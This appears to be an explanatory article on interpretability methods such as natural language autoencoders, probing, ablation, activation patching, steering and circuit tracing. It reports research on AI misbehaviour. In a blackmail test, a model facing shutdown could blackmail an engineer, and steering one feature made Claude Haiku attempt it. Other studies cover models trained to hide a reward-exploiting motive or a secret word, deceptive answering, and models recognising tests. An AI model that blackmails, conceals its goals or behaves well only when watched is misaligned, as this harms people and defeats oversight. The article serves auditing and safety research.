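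The most ambitious application concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one test, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and expressed no suspicion, but a description of its internal state contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

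To measure this, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript, described the activation at each, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model flagged any of the 50 descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a public summary of the work, reports that 16% of transcripts showed awareness on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% for ordinary conversations. It exceeded 5% on ten of sixteen evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion.

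These percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, and one flag is enough to count it as aware, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. When the researchers steered the model towards the idea that it was being tested, measured awareness rose on all six evaluations, and it fell when they steered the other way. When they rewrote prompts to look more like real requests, it fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were no larger than the noise.

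The measure also missed some of the awareness that the model expressed openly on the blackmail test, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the openly expressed suspicion didn't mention it. Descriptions that don't mention suspicion are therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

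Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The researchers had first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They had then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal why. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if it found the motive behind the odd behaviour.

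With an NLA but no access to the training data, the auditing agent won 12 to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA helped the agent connect the odd behaviours to their common cause, but didn't help it find noticeably more of them. When the agent could search the documents about the invented study, it did well without an NLA.

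The choice of layer makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers placed the NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier work on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer described individual biases but didn't mention reward models. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't have earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

The other is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study, even though the text used to train the NLA did not. Li and colleagues showed that a reader can answer from such knowledge. Some of the mentions may therefore have come from the verbalizer, prompted by chocolate in a recipe, rather than from anything the target represented at that moment. This matters a great deal for the claim that the description reports a particular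 state, but hardly at all for the audit, which aims to discover by any means what the model has learned.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence on this point. The researchers took models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and had an NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Subtraction should remove much of what both models encode about the text, so the difference should mostly reflect the fine-tuning. An NLA could also be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of its original model without retraining, so auditors could use a verbalizer that had never learned the secret.

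### Hidden codes and false claims

Since the reward doesn't require readable English, the two halves of an NLA could develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes should disrupt a code that depends on exact wording, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

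Denamganaï got a similar result with a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. When an outside model reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% as far as it did when the description was swapped for one of a different conversation. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2% as far. The descriptions therefore mostly mean what they appear to mean, but about one rewording in twenty moved the reconstruction more than 25% as far, and reading the text gave no hint as to which.

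False claims are a more serious problem. For text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Its general claims were more reliable. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), a grading model judged 64% of the NLA's claims about themes to be right, but only 28% of those about named people and things and 24% of those about details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

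The reconstructions improved during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. Deleting a true claim raised the error more on average than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the change in error is only weak evidence of whether any given claim is true.

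### Identifying a state and describing what it does

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong test for an explanation. They distinguish an identifying clause, which picks out a state, from a characterizing clause, which describes what the state does. Their example describes a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right region of activation space from the mention of apologetic words alone.

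In that case, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction. The score compares two vectors and doesn't take into account what the model does next, so an accurate account of the state's role and a false one get the same score if they lead to the same vector.

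Šekrst and Geld also apply this to the Dallas prompt. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first shows how the model could get from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both descriptions the same score.

The claim-deletion experiment supports part of this argument. If the score measured truth, a false claim related to the text should contribute no more to it than an unrelated one. It contributed more, as we would expect if the score rewards words that lead the reconstructor close to the right region. True claims contributed the most, however, so the score does favour accurate identifying clauses on average. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any characterizing clauses. For those, Šekrst and Geld rely on the form of the loss, which shows that the score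 can miss a false account of a state's role but not how often it does.

In the editing experiments, changing "reward" to "penalty" moved the reconstruction and changed the model's behaviour, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that words characterizing the state can move the reconstruction, but that they affect the score only through that movement. The researchers learned about the state's role by steering the model and watching its answers. A false description that produced the same reconstruction would have scored equally well.

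This reply seems right, but the two kinds of clause are harder to separate than the example about bad news suggests. If a model represents the word "rabbit" at the line break as the coming rhyme, then a description that mentions a planned rhyme may well help identify the state, and a good reconstruction is some evidence for that description. But reconstruction can't show that the represented plan determines the rhyme.

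Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the change from even to odd numbers under steering as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about its situation. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference vector may act much like an extra line in the prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of answer.

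### How false a description can be and still score well

Zhang and Turner tested an extreme form of the argument and found that an NLA can reach almost the normal FVE with descriptions that are almost entirely false. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with the published code, but gave one a false warm start, for which they asked Claude to make every statement about the text false. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had reached 0.68, against 0.70, but a grading model found only 0.7% of its claims about the text plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA.

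Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. In another version, Zhang and Turner had the verbalizer end every description with a sentence about the need to destroy Carthage, and reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the text can help, because the reconstructor can learn which activations they go with. The false descriptions also usually quoted the last token correctly, which may explain much of the reconstruction accuracy. An NLA trained to write only about the end of the text reached an FVE of 0.67.

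Reinforcement learning lowered the normal NLA's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. The Opus 4.6 NLA, whose rate of false claims stayed flat, was much more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61. Zhang and Turner used one small, older model and relatively little training data, so their percentages probably don't carry over to larger models. But one example is enough to support their main result, that a high FVE doesn't guarantee true descriptions.

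Denamganaï measured how well the reconstructor detects a single false claim in an otherwise accurate description. The test reconstructed activations from a true description and several alternatives, then checked which was closest to the actual activation. The true description gave the closer match in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". With 35 conversations, the margin of error for the second result runs from 47% to 73%, so it may be no better than chance.

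The geometry explains why. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation, and changing one token moved it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For directions at right angles, the cosines multiply:

cos θ = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

This gives θ ≈ 22.06°, so the false claim adds only about 0.06 degrees to the error, matching Denamganaï's measurement. Harmless rewordings added 1.78 degrees on average, so the score penalised a true description in different words far more than a false one in nearly the same words.

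These tests covered only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about what a model intends might be easier or harder to check with the reconstructor; nobody has shown which. A small probe trained on the reconstructor's output could distinguish original descriptions from altered ones much better than the standard score could. It might also help detect the false claims, but Denamganaï has not yet tried it on them.

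Some researchers are trying to train verbalizers to give more accurate descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse outputs. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* proposes adding a fact-checking reward. Such methods can teach a verbalizer not to invent quotations, because someone can compare a quotation with the text, but there is no comparable check for claims about what a state does.

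### Outside checks, and where they run out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They warn that the verbalizer is a black box, that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, and that its descriptions may include conclusions that the activation doesn't contain. They also suspect that some information in activations can't be put into words. They advise people to read the descriptions for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. They did this themselves, using the training data to check the descriptions of the Russian replies and attribution graphs to check those of the rigged tool.

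Anthropic was less restrained in the headline of its public summary, where it claimed to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", though the summary also included a warning further down that the descriptions can be wrong. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who read only the headline might treat a description as testimony, or the absence of a worrying description as proof of innocence.

The main objection to relying on outside checks is that they are easiest to find in the cases where they matter least. Researchers can search the training data for the cause of a strange reply, but no record exists of whether a model believed it was in a test. They know the motive they gave a deliberately misaligned model, but they would have no known motive to check against if a commercial model had picked up a hidden goal by accident. Even the three comparisons for evaluation awareness only establish that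 some state responds to the difference between tests and real use. A state that represented "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is formatted like a benchmark" would respond in much the same way.

The objection is strong against accepting a description of a hidden goal without further evidence, but steering can provide such evidence. It doesn't require knowing the correct description in advance, only predicting how the model's behaviour should change if the proposed description is right. Šekrst and Geld base their own remedy on this.

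### Testing a clause by editing it

They propose that users of NLAs put identifying clauses and characterizing clauses in separate fields and mark every untested characterization as a hypothesis. To test one, a researcher would edit the clause, run both versions through the reconstructor and compare the reconstructions. If they are the same, the score is not evidence for the clause, which stays marked as a hypothesis. If they differ, the researcher steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. The rhyme and reward experiments used this method, and the proposal is to apply it routinely to a sample of clauses.

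Suppose a description of a model's state during a safety test says "the model is behaving well because it suspects a test". A researcher could change "suspects a test" to "believes the situation is real", then steer the model with the difference between the states reconstructed from the two descriptions. If the original description is right, the model should behave worse, or at least differently. If its behaviour doesn't change, the suspicion may have been present without affecting the behaviour, or the verbalizer may have described a suspicion that wasn't there.

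Denamganaï's measurements suggest that the first step needs a stricter rule. Almost any edit moves the reconstruction a little, and a harmless rewording can change the error more than a false claim does. The steering formula also scales every difference to a chosen size, even one that is mostly noise. A fair test would therefore compare the edit with a rewording that keeps the meaning, and steer with both. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their reward edit with a random vector, which is easier to beat.

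A failed test would also be hard to interpret. The rhyme edit worked only about half the time, even though the researchers already understood the behaviour, and success can depend on choosing the right layer. A hidden goal might affect behaviour only in rare situations, so the researcher would have to find a prompt that brings it out before steering could have a visible effect. Even if steering does change the model's behaviour, the difference vector may have added a new idea to the model's state instead of altering one already there.

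## How do researchers test what a part of the state does?

Researchers test what a part of the state does by changing it while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. They often choose the part with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

### What an accurate probe shows

If a linear probe trained on reviews labelled positive or negative also sorts new reviews correctly, sentiment is decodable from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives several reasons why the model may still not use it. The probe may have learned something correlated with sentiment, or sentiment may have no effect on the later layers. A flexible enough probe can even fit noise. Researchers check for this with control tasks, training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels to see how well it does.

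A probe can classify every example correctly and still measure a mixture of things. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a simple case. Let T be 1 when a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 when it praises the food and 0 otherwise. A probe with the score T + 0.5N gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its score also depends on whether the review praises the food.

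Klein then trained many probes on two open models, using reviews in which the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes that were about as accurate as the best one, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 25 to 83% of the average gap between the scores for good and bad service. The shift was much smaller when the two opinions were uncorrelated in the training data.

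Klein's probes examine what a score tracks in the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026) compares a probe with the model's own answers. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, judged whether candidate sentences were valid. It answered "yes" on all 1,200 trials, although the correct answer was "no" on half of them. A probe on its activations got 89.8% of the same trials right, including trials with sentence structures left out of its training. Much of this accuracy came from the wording of the candidates, since a probe given only the candidate reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 for the original probe.

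With the original wording, the model's choice clearly didn't depend on the information that the probe found. But when the researchers negated the question, which reversed all the correct answers, the model's accuracy fell to 38%, below chance. Some of the information therefore did push the model toward wrong answers under the new wording, so whether a model uses information can depend on the prompt.

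Whether a readable representation is causal can also depend on the stage of training. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before they become causal. It counts a representation as causal only if an edit along the probe's direction changes the answer more than matched control edits do.

Failing to decode something is weak evidence too. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the output even though a probe and two kinds of lens had failed to decode the answer.

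### Which parts of a probe's direction matter

In another September 2026 study, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues started with a probe and then tested its parts by experiment. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". Their probe, a single direction at layer 20, told true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction from the state flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affected behaviour.

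They then used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 entries to find out which parts of the direction were responsible. They ranked the entries by how closely each one's direction d_i matched the probe's weights w, measured by |w · d_i|, and ranked them again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each. The top 200 entries in the two rankings had only 22 in common. To test a set of entries, they subtracted its contribution,

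h → h − Σ f_i d_i

where f_i is the strength of entry i and the sum runs over the set. Each set in the table has 16 entries.

| Entries removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
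| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the entries closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's score three times as much as removing those high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. It also took away more of the state, so the size of the edit doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped. The best set was chosen by how strongly each entry was active as well as how closely it matched the probe. The probe was therefore a useful guide to the model's behaviour, but only when its weights were combined with the entries' activity.

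The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout, so the flips were not a sign that it had broken down. They did not make it honest either. In a run with 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The experiment shows that these entries push the answer towards "True", but it does not show how the model deceives. It covers only one model and one layer.

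### Removing a part

Removing a part in this way is called ablation. If the behaviour continues, the part wasn't necessary for it, at least when the rest of the network can respond to the removal. If the behaviour fails, the part may have been necessary, depending on what the researcher put in its place.

Zero ablation sets the part to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average, and resample ablation gives it the value it had on another input. These methods can give quite different estimates of the part's importance. In the exclusive-or network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, the neuron h₂ is 1 only for the input (1, 1). Setting it to zero leaves the other three outputs correct but gives an output of 2 for (1, 1), so the average squared error is 1. Mean ablation sets h₂ to 0.25 and gives an error of 0.75. Resample ablation, with values drawn at random from the four inputs, gives an error of 1.5,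 twice that of mean ablation.

The output of 2 also comes from a state that no input can produce, because the first neuron's value means that both inputs are 1 and the second's means that they are not both 1. A language model's later layers weren't trained on such impossible states, so a large effect may be partly due to the state being unusual. Resample ablation gives the part a value it can actually take, but that value can still be inconsistent with the rest of the state.

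In 2024 Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the part with the constant that damages performance least, so any remaining damage can't be due to a poor choice of constant. This helps when using zero or the mean is misleading, but for h₂ the best constant is the mean, and an input of (1, 1) still gives an impossible state.

Ablation provides little evidence about whether a part is sufficient, because testing that requires putting the part back. *DecodeShare* (2026) used both tests on a set of directions that models seemed to share across tasks when generating text. Removing these directions made performance collapse, while removing the same number of control directions with matched energy left it near normal. The researchers then restored the directions to see how much of the original decision came back.

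### Patching between two prompts

Activation patching replaces a part with its value from a carefully chosen second prompt. A common example uses this pair:

Clean: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

Corrupted: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The correct continuation is "Mary" for the clean prompt and "John" for the corrupted one. The prompts are the same length and differ in one name, so each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

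The researcher first runs the clean prompt and saves the activations. Next comes a run on the corrupted prompt, in which the researcher overwrites one activation, such as the output of one attention head at the last position, with the saved value. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If m is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the normalised effect is

effect = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

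Suppose m is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching. The effect is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch left m unchanged, and 1 means it restored all of the difference. Effects can also be negative or exceed 1, and the effects of different parts need not add up to 1.

Restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to recover the answer, given everything the two prompts have in common. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the clean one is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda explained in a 2024 guide. If the answer needs two heads to work together, restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one loses it. If each head can supply the answer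 by itself, restoring one is enough, and corrupting one has no effect. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would miss the heads in one of these cases.

The result also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. Patching can't detect the parts that represent "store" here, because both prompts mention a store. Some early studies corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the input vectors, which can produce states unlike any that real text causes. In 2023 Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared this with swapping in another real token. They found that the two methods could identify different parts of the model as important, and recommended swapping tokens.

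*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* applied patching to image models trained to count objects, transplanting activations between clean and corrupted images. The researchers also trained probes to read the count from the activations. The probes could read it from some activations that did not affect the model's output, and could not read it from some that did. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* likewise found that several signals about nested brackets were decodable but had different causal roles.

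### Attribution patching

Patching every neuron at every position would take a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each activation would affect m:

change in m ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is ReLU(a − 1), where the activation a is 0 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean one. Patching the clean value into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. But the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is also zero, and the researcher would wrongly discard this activation.

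Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the slope at several points between the two runs. In this example, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. Researchers can also use the quick estimate to choose candidates and then patch those exactly. This removes false positives but doesn't find parts that the estimate missed.

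Tiwari and colleagues ranked entries by sensitivity, using the slope without multiplying it by how far an activation moves. A high-ranking entry could therefore be nearly inactive, which may be one reason removing the top 16 entries flipped only 5.4% of answers.

### Steering

If steering along a direction changes the behaviour as expected, adding the direction is sufficient to cause the change. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction, since ordinary text may never move the state that far along it. Researchers can test whether the direction is necessary by removing it, or steering the opposite way, on prompts that already produce the behaviour.

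A lack of effect is difficult to interpret because the steering may have been too weak. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that steering along a direction that revealed the truth perfectly had no effect on answers at four strengths, up to 8.6% of the typical size of the state. One of the models gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of these strengths. It had also given none before steering, so the test could have detected only an increase.

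It helps to check first that steering can change the answers at all. If it can't, a lack of effect is not evidence that the model doesn't use the signal. Steering harder until the answers change doesn't solve this, because strong enough steering in almost any direction will disrupt a model.

### Causal scrubbing

The methods described so far test one part at a time. Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis about what several parts compute. If the hypothesis is correct, some inputs are interchangeable for a given part. The researcher repeatedly replaces that part's activation with its activation on an interchangeable input, does the same for the other parts, and checks whether the model's behaviour is preserved.

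A correct hypothesis about the exclusive-or network is that h₂ depends only on whether both inputs are 1. Under this hypothesis, researchers can replace the value of h₂ for (0, 1) with its value for (0, 0) or (1, 0), and the output stays the same because all three values are 0. Under the false hypothesis that h₂ depends only on the first input, they can replace its value for (1, 1) with its value for (1, 0), which changes the output from the correct 0 to 2.

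Scrubbing under the false hypothesis produces an average squared error of 1, compared with 1.5 when h₂ comes from a random input. The hypothesis is wrong but still recovers a third of the lost performance, because the first input carries some information about whether both are 1. A partial score in a language model likewise doesn't show that the hypothesis is correct.

If the behaviour survives, the information that the hypothesis keeps is sufficient for it on the inputs tested, though some of that information may be unnecessary. A hypothesis under which no two inputs are interchangeable always passes because the test changes nothing, so researchers have to prefer hypotheses that rule out more. Errors in different parts can also cancel out, allowing a false hypothesis to pass.

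### When later layers compensate

In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small using prompts like the one about Mary and John, and found "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the last position. When they ablated these heads, the gap between the two names' scores fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying. Someone who had run only the ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

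McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole attention layers in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found it in several families of models, though it was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt. One cause is that a model rescales the final vector to a standard size before computing its scores. If ablation makes the vector smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda found that this could restore up to 30% of the ablated head's direct contribution.

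Researchers can correct for this by measuring the head's direct contribution while holding all the later parts at their original values. This shows what the head normally does, whereas ordinary ablation shows how the model behaves without it. Researchers can also ablate the main heads and their backups together if they know which heads are the backups.

### When a patch opens an unused pathway

Patching only one direction of an activation is more precise than replacing the whole activation, but it can create a cause that wasn't there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda demonstrated the problem in 2023. A small example is a network that turns an input x, either 1 or −1, into the state (x, 0, x) and computes

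y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero in normal runs, so the third alone determines the output. With a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of −1, patching only along the direction halfway between the axes of the first two numbers changes the corrupted state from (−1, 0, −1) to (0, 1, −1). The output changes from −1 to 1, as in the clean run. The normalised effect is therefore 1, even though the patched direction plays no part in the network's normal computation. This happens because the first number differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the second number, which affects the output.

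Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, using the same task with names. To fix the problem, they split the direction into a part that changes the output of the following weights and a part that doesn't, then patch only the part that does. In the example, that part is the second number, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitively correct explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found came from how they trained and evaluated their directions. If so, failing the test doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, but it is still a good reason to look for the pathway that normally carries the information.

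### When a meaningless direction works too

Researchers usually compare their edits with random ones, but *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows that this comparison may be too easy. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but they almost never mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the expert's choice.

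In the strongest case, a direction fitted to the expert's choice predicted that choice very accurately, and editing the state along it had a larger effect than editing along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure but with the labels for the expert's choice scrambled. Editing along this direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from something other than which option the expert chose.

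Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments haven't established the causal link, since the information could take a route they didn't test. Eftekharizadeh also recommends measuring how much each edit changes the state, because directions of equal length can lead to edits of very different sizes. One result in a fourth model did pass the scrambled-label test, but unequal edit sizes made it hard to interpret.

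### How the methods compare

Mueller and colleagues published the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to compare methods on a common set of four tasks and five models. One track tests how well methods find the components and connections a model needs for a task. Each method ranks them by importance, and the benchmark measures how much of the model's original performance remains when different numbers of the top-ranked ones are kept. Attribution patching and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best, so the linear approximation seems to cause less error in practice than the example with a single ReLU might suggest.

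The other track tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list. Distributed alignment search did best. It trains a set of directions so that patching them changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. This gives it an advantage because the benchmark also scores methods by patching. Makelov and colleagues had shown that this kind of search can find unused pathways. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the hidden vector.

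### Predicting which features will steer

Testing every feature in a large dictionary takes a lot of time, so it would help to know in advance which ones are worth testing. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, looked at which later features each feature influences. They asked a Claude model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to represent green. The two features were active on similar text and promoted similar words, but suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

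The features' downstream connections explained the difference. The feature that affected the answer fed into features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model say "green". The other fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, as web pages do. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue. The first experiment therefore showed only that the feature had no effect on the answer to that prompt.

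Goel and colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, scoring it 0 if it put the right feature first and 1 if it put it last, so guessing would average 0.5. With only the text that most strongly activates each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding each feature's downstream connections improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355.

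The method also helped in a blackmail test on Claude Haiku 4.5, similar to the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used. Several features seemed to concern desperation, but only one had connections that suggested acting on it rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model attempt blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. Because there were so few groups and the scores were modest, the connections are more useful for choosing what to test first than for replacing the test.

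## How are the parts joined into an account of how an answer was computed?

Changing one part of a state can show that the part affects the answer, but an account of how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin" also needs the steps in between. Researchers usually look for these steps with circuit tracing, in which they find connections in a more readable substitute for the model and then test them on the model itself. Two newer approaches avoid rebuilding activations, one by splitting up the model's weights and the other by training models with few connections from the start.

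### What a list of features leaves out

Suppose sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a "Texas" feature at one layer and a "say Austin" feature at a later one. The "Texas" feature may have helped activate the "say Austin" feature, or "Dallas" in the prompt may have activated each of them separately. The SAEs would find the same features either way, because each SAE describes the activations at its own layer, not how the network computed them.

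Patching could show whether one feature affects another, but even a short prompt can have millions of pairs to test. The effect is also hard to work out from the weights, because an SAE feature usually mixes many neurons. Following it through an MLP means tracking a very large number of nonlinear functions, and its effect depends on what else is active.

A transcoder avoids this by taking the MLP's place. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, it imitates what the MLP does to its input instead of reconstructing an activation. If the MLP turns x into y, the transcoder computes

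a = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

ŷ = W_dec a + c

and training reduces ‖y − ŷ‖² while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry is a feature that reads one direction and writes another. The nonlinear function is now inside the feature, so the connection from one feature to a later one along the residual stream is a single fixed number, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes and the direction the later one reads.

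Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version that Anthropic used for the Dallas prompt, the cross-layer transcoder or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The imitation of the MLP at layer l is therefore a sum over all the layers up to l:

ŷ(l) = W(1→l) a(1) + W(2→l) a(2) + … + W(l→l) a(l)

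where a(1) is the list of feature strengths at layer 1 and W(1→l) holds the directions that those features write at layer l.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the chains that researchers have to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path in which Copenhagen features only activated other Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed them into features at the first layer, and the average path through the graph fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is about 22%.

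### Building the graph

Circuit tracing begins with a replacement model, which substitutes the CLT's output for every MLP's output and leaves the attention layers unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for a small, 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, the replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. A replacement whose choice differs from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer. The outputs differ partly because errors build up, since each layer starts from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

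For a particular prompt, the researchers therefore correct the replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add an error node equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the CLT's estimate of it. They also freeze the attention weights, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same output as the original model. This is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanism, because the error nodes would make the outputs match even if the features were useless.

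Freezing also makes the connections linear. The contribution of an active feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t that run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. Suppose "Texas" has a strength of 5 and a weight of 0.6 to "say Austin", "say a capital" has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5, and an error node contributes −1 (all invented numbers). The input to "say Austin" is then 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. If this is above the feature's threshold, the feature becomes active, and the researcher knows how much each source contributed. In the substitute these sums are exact, whereas attribution patching only estimates effects in the original.

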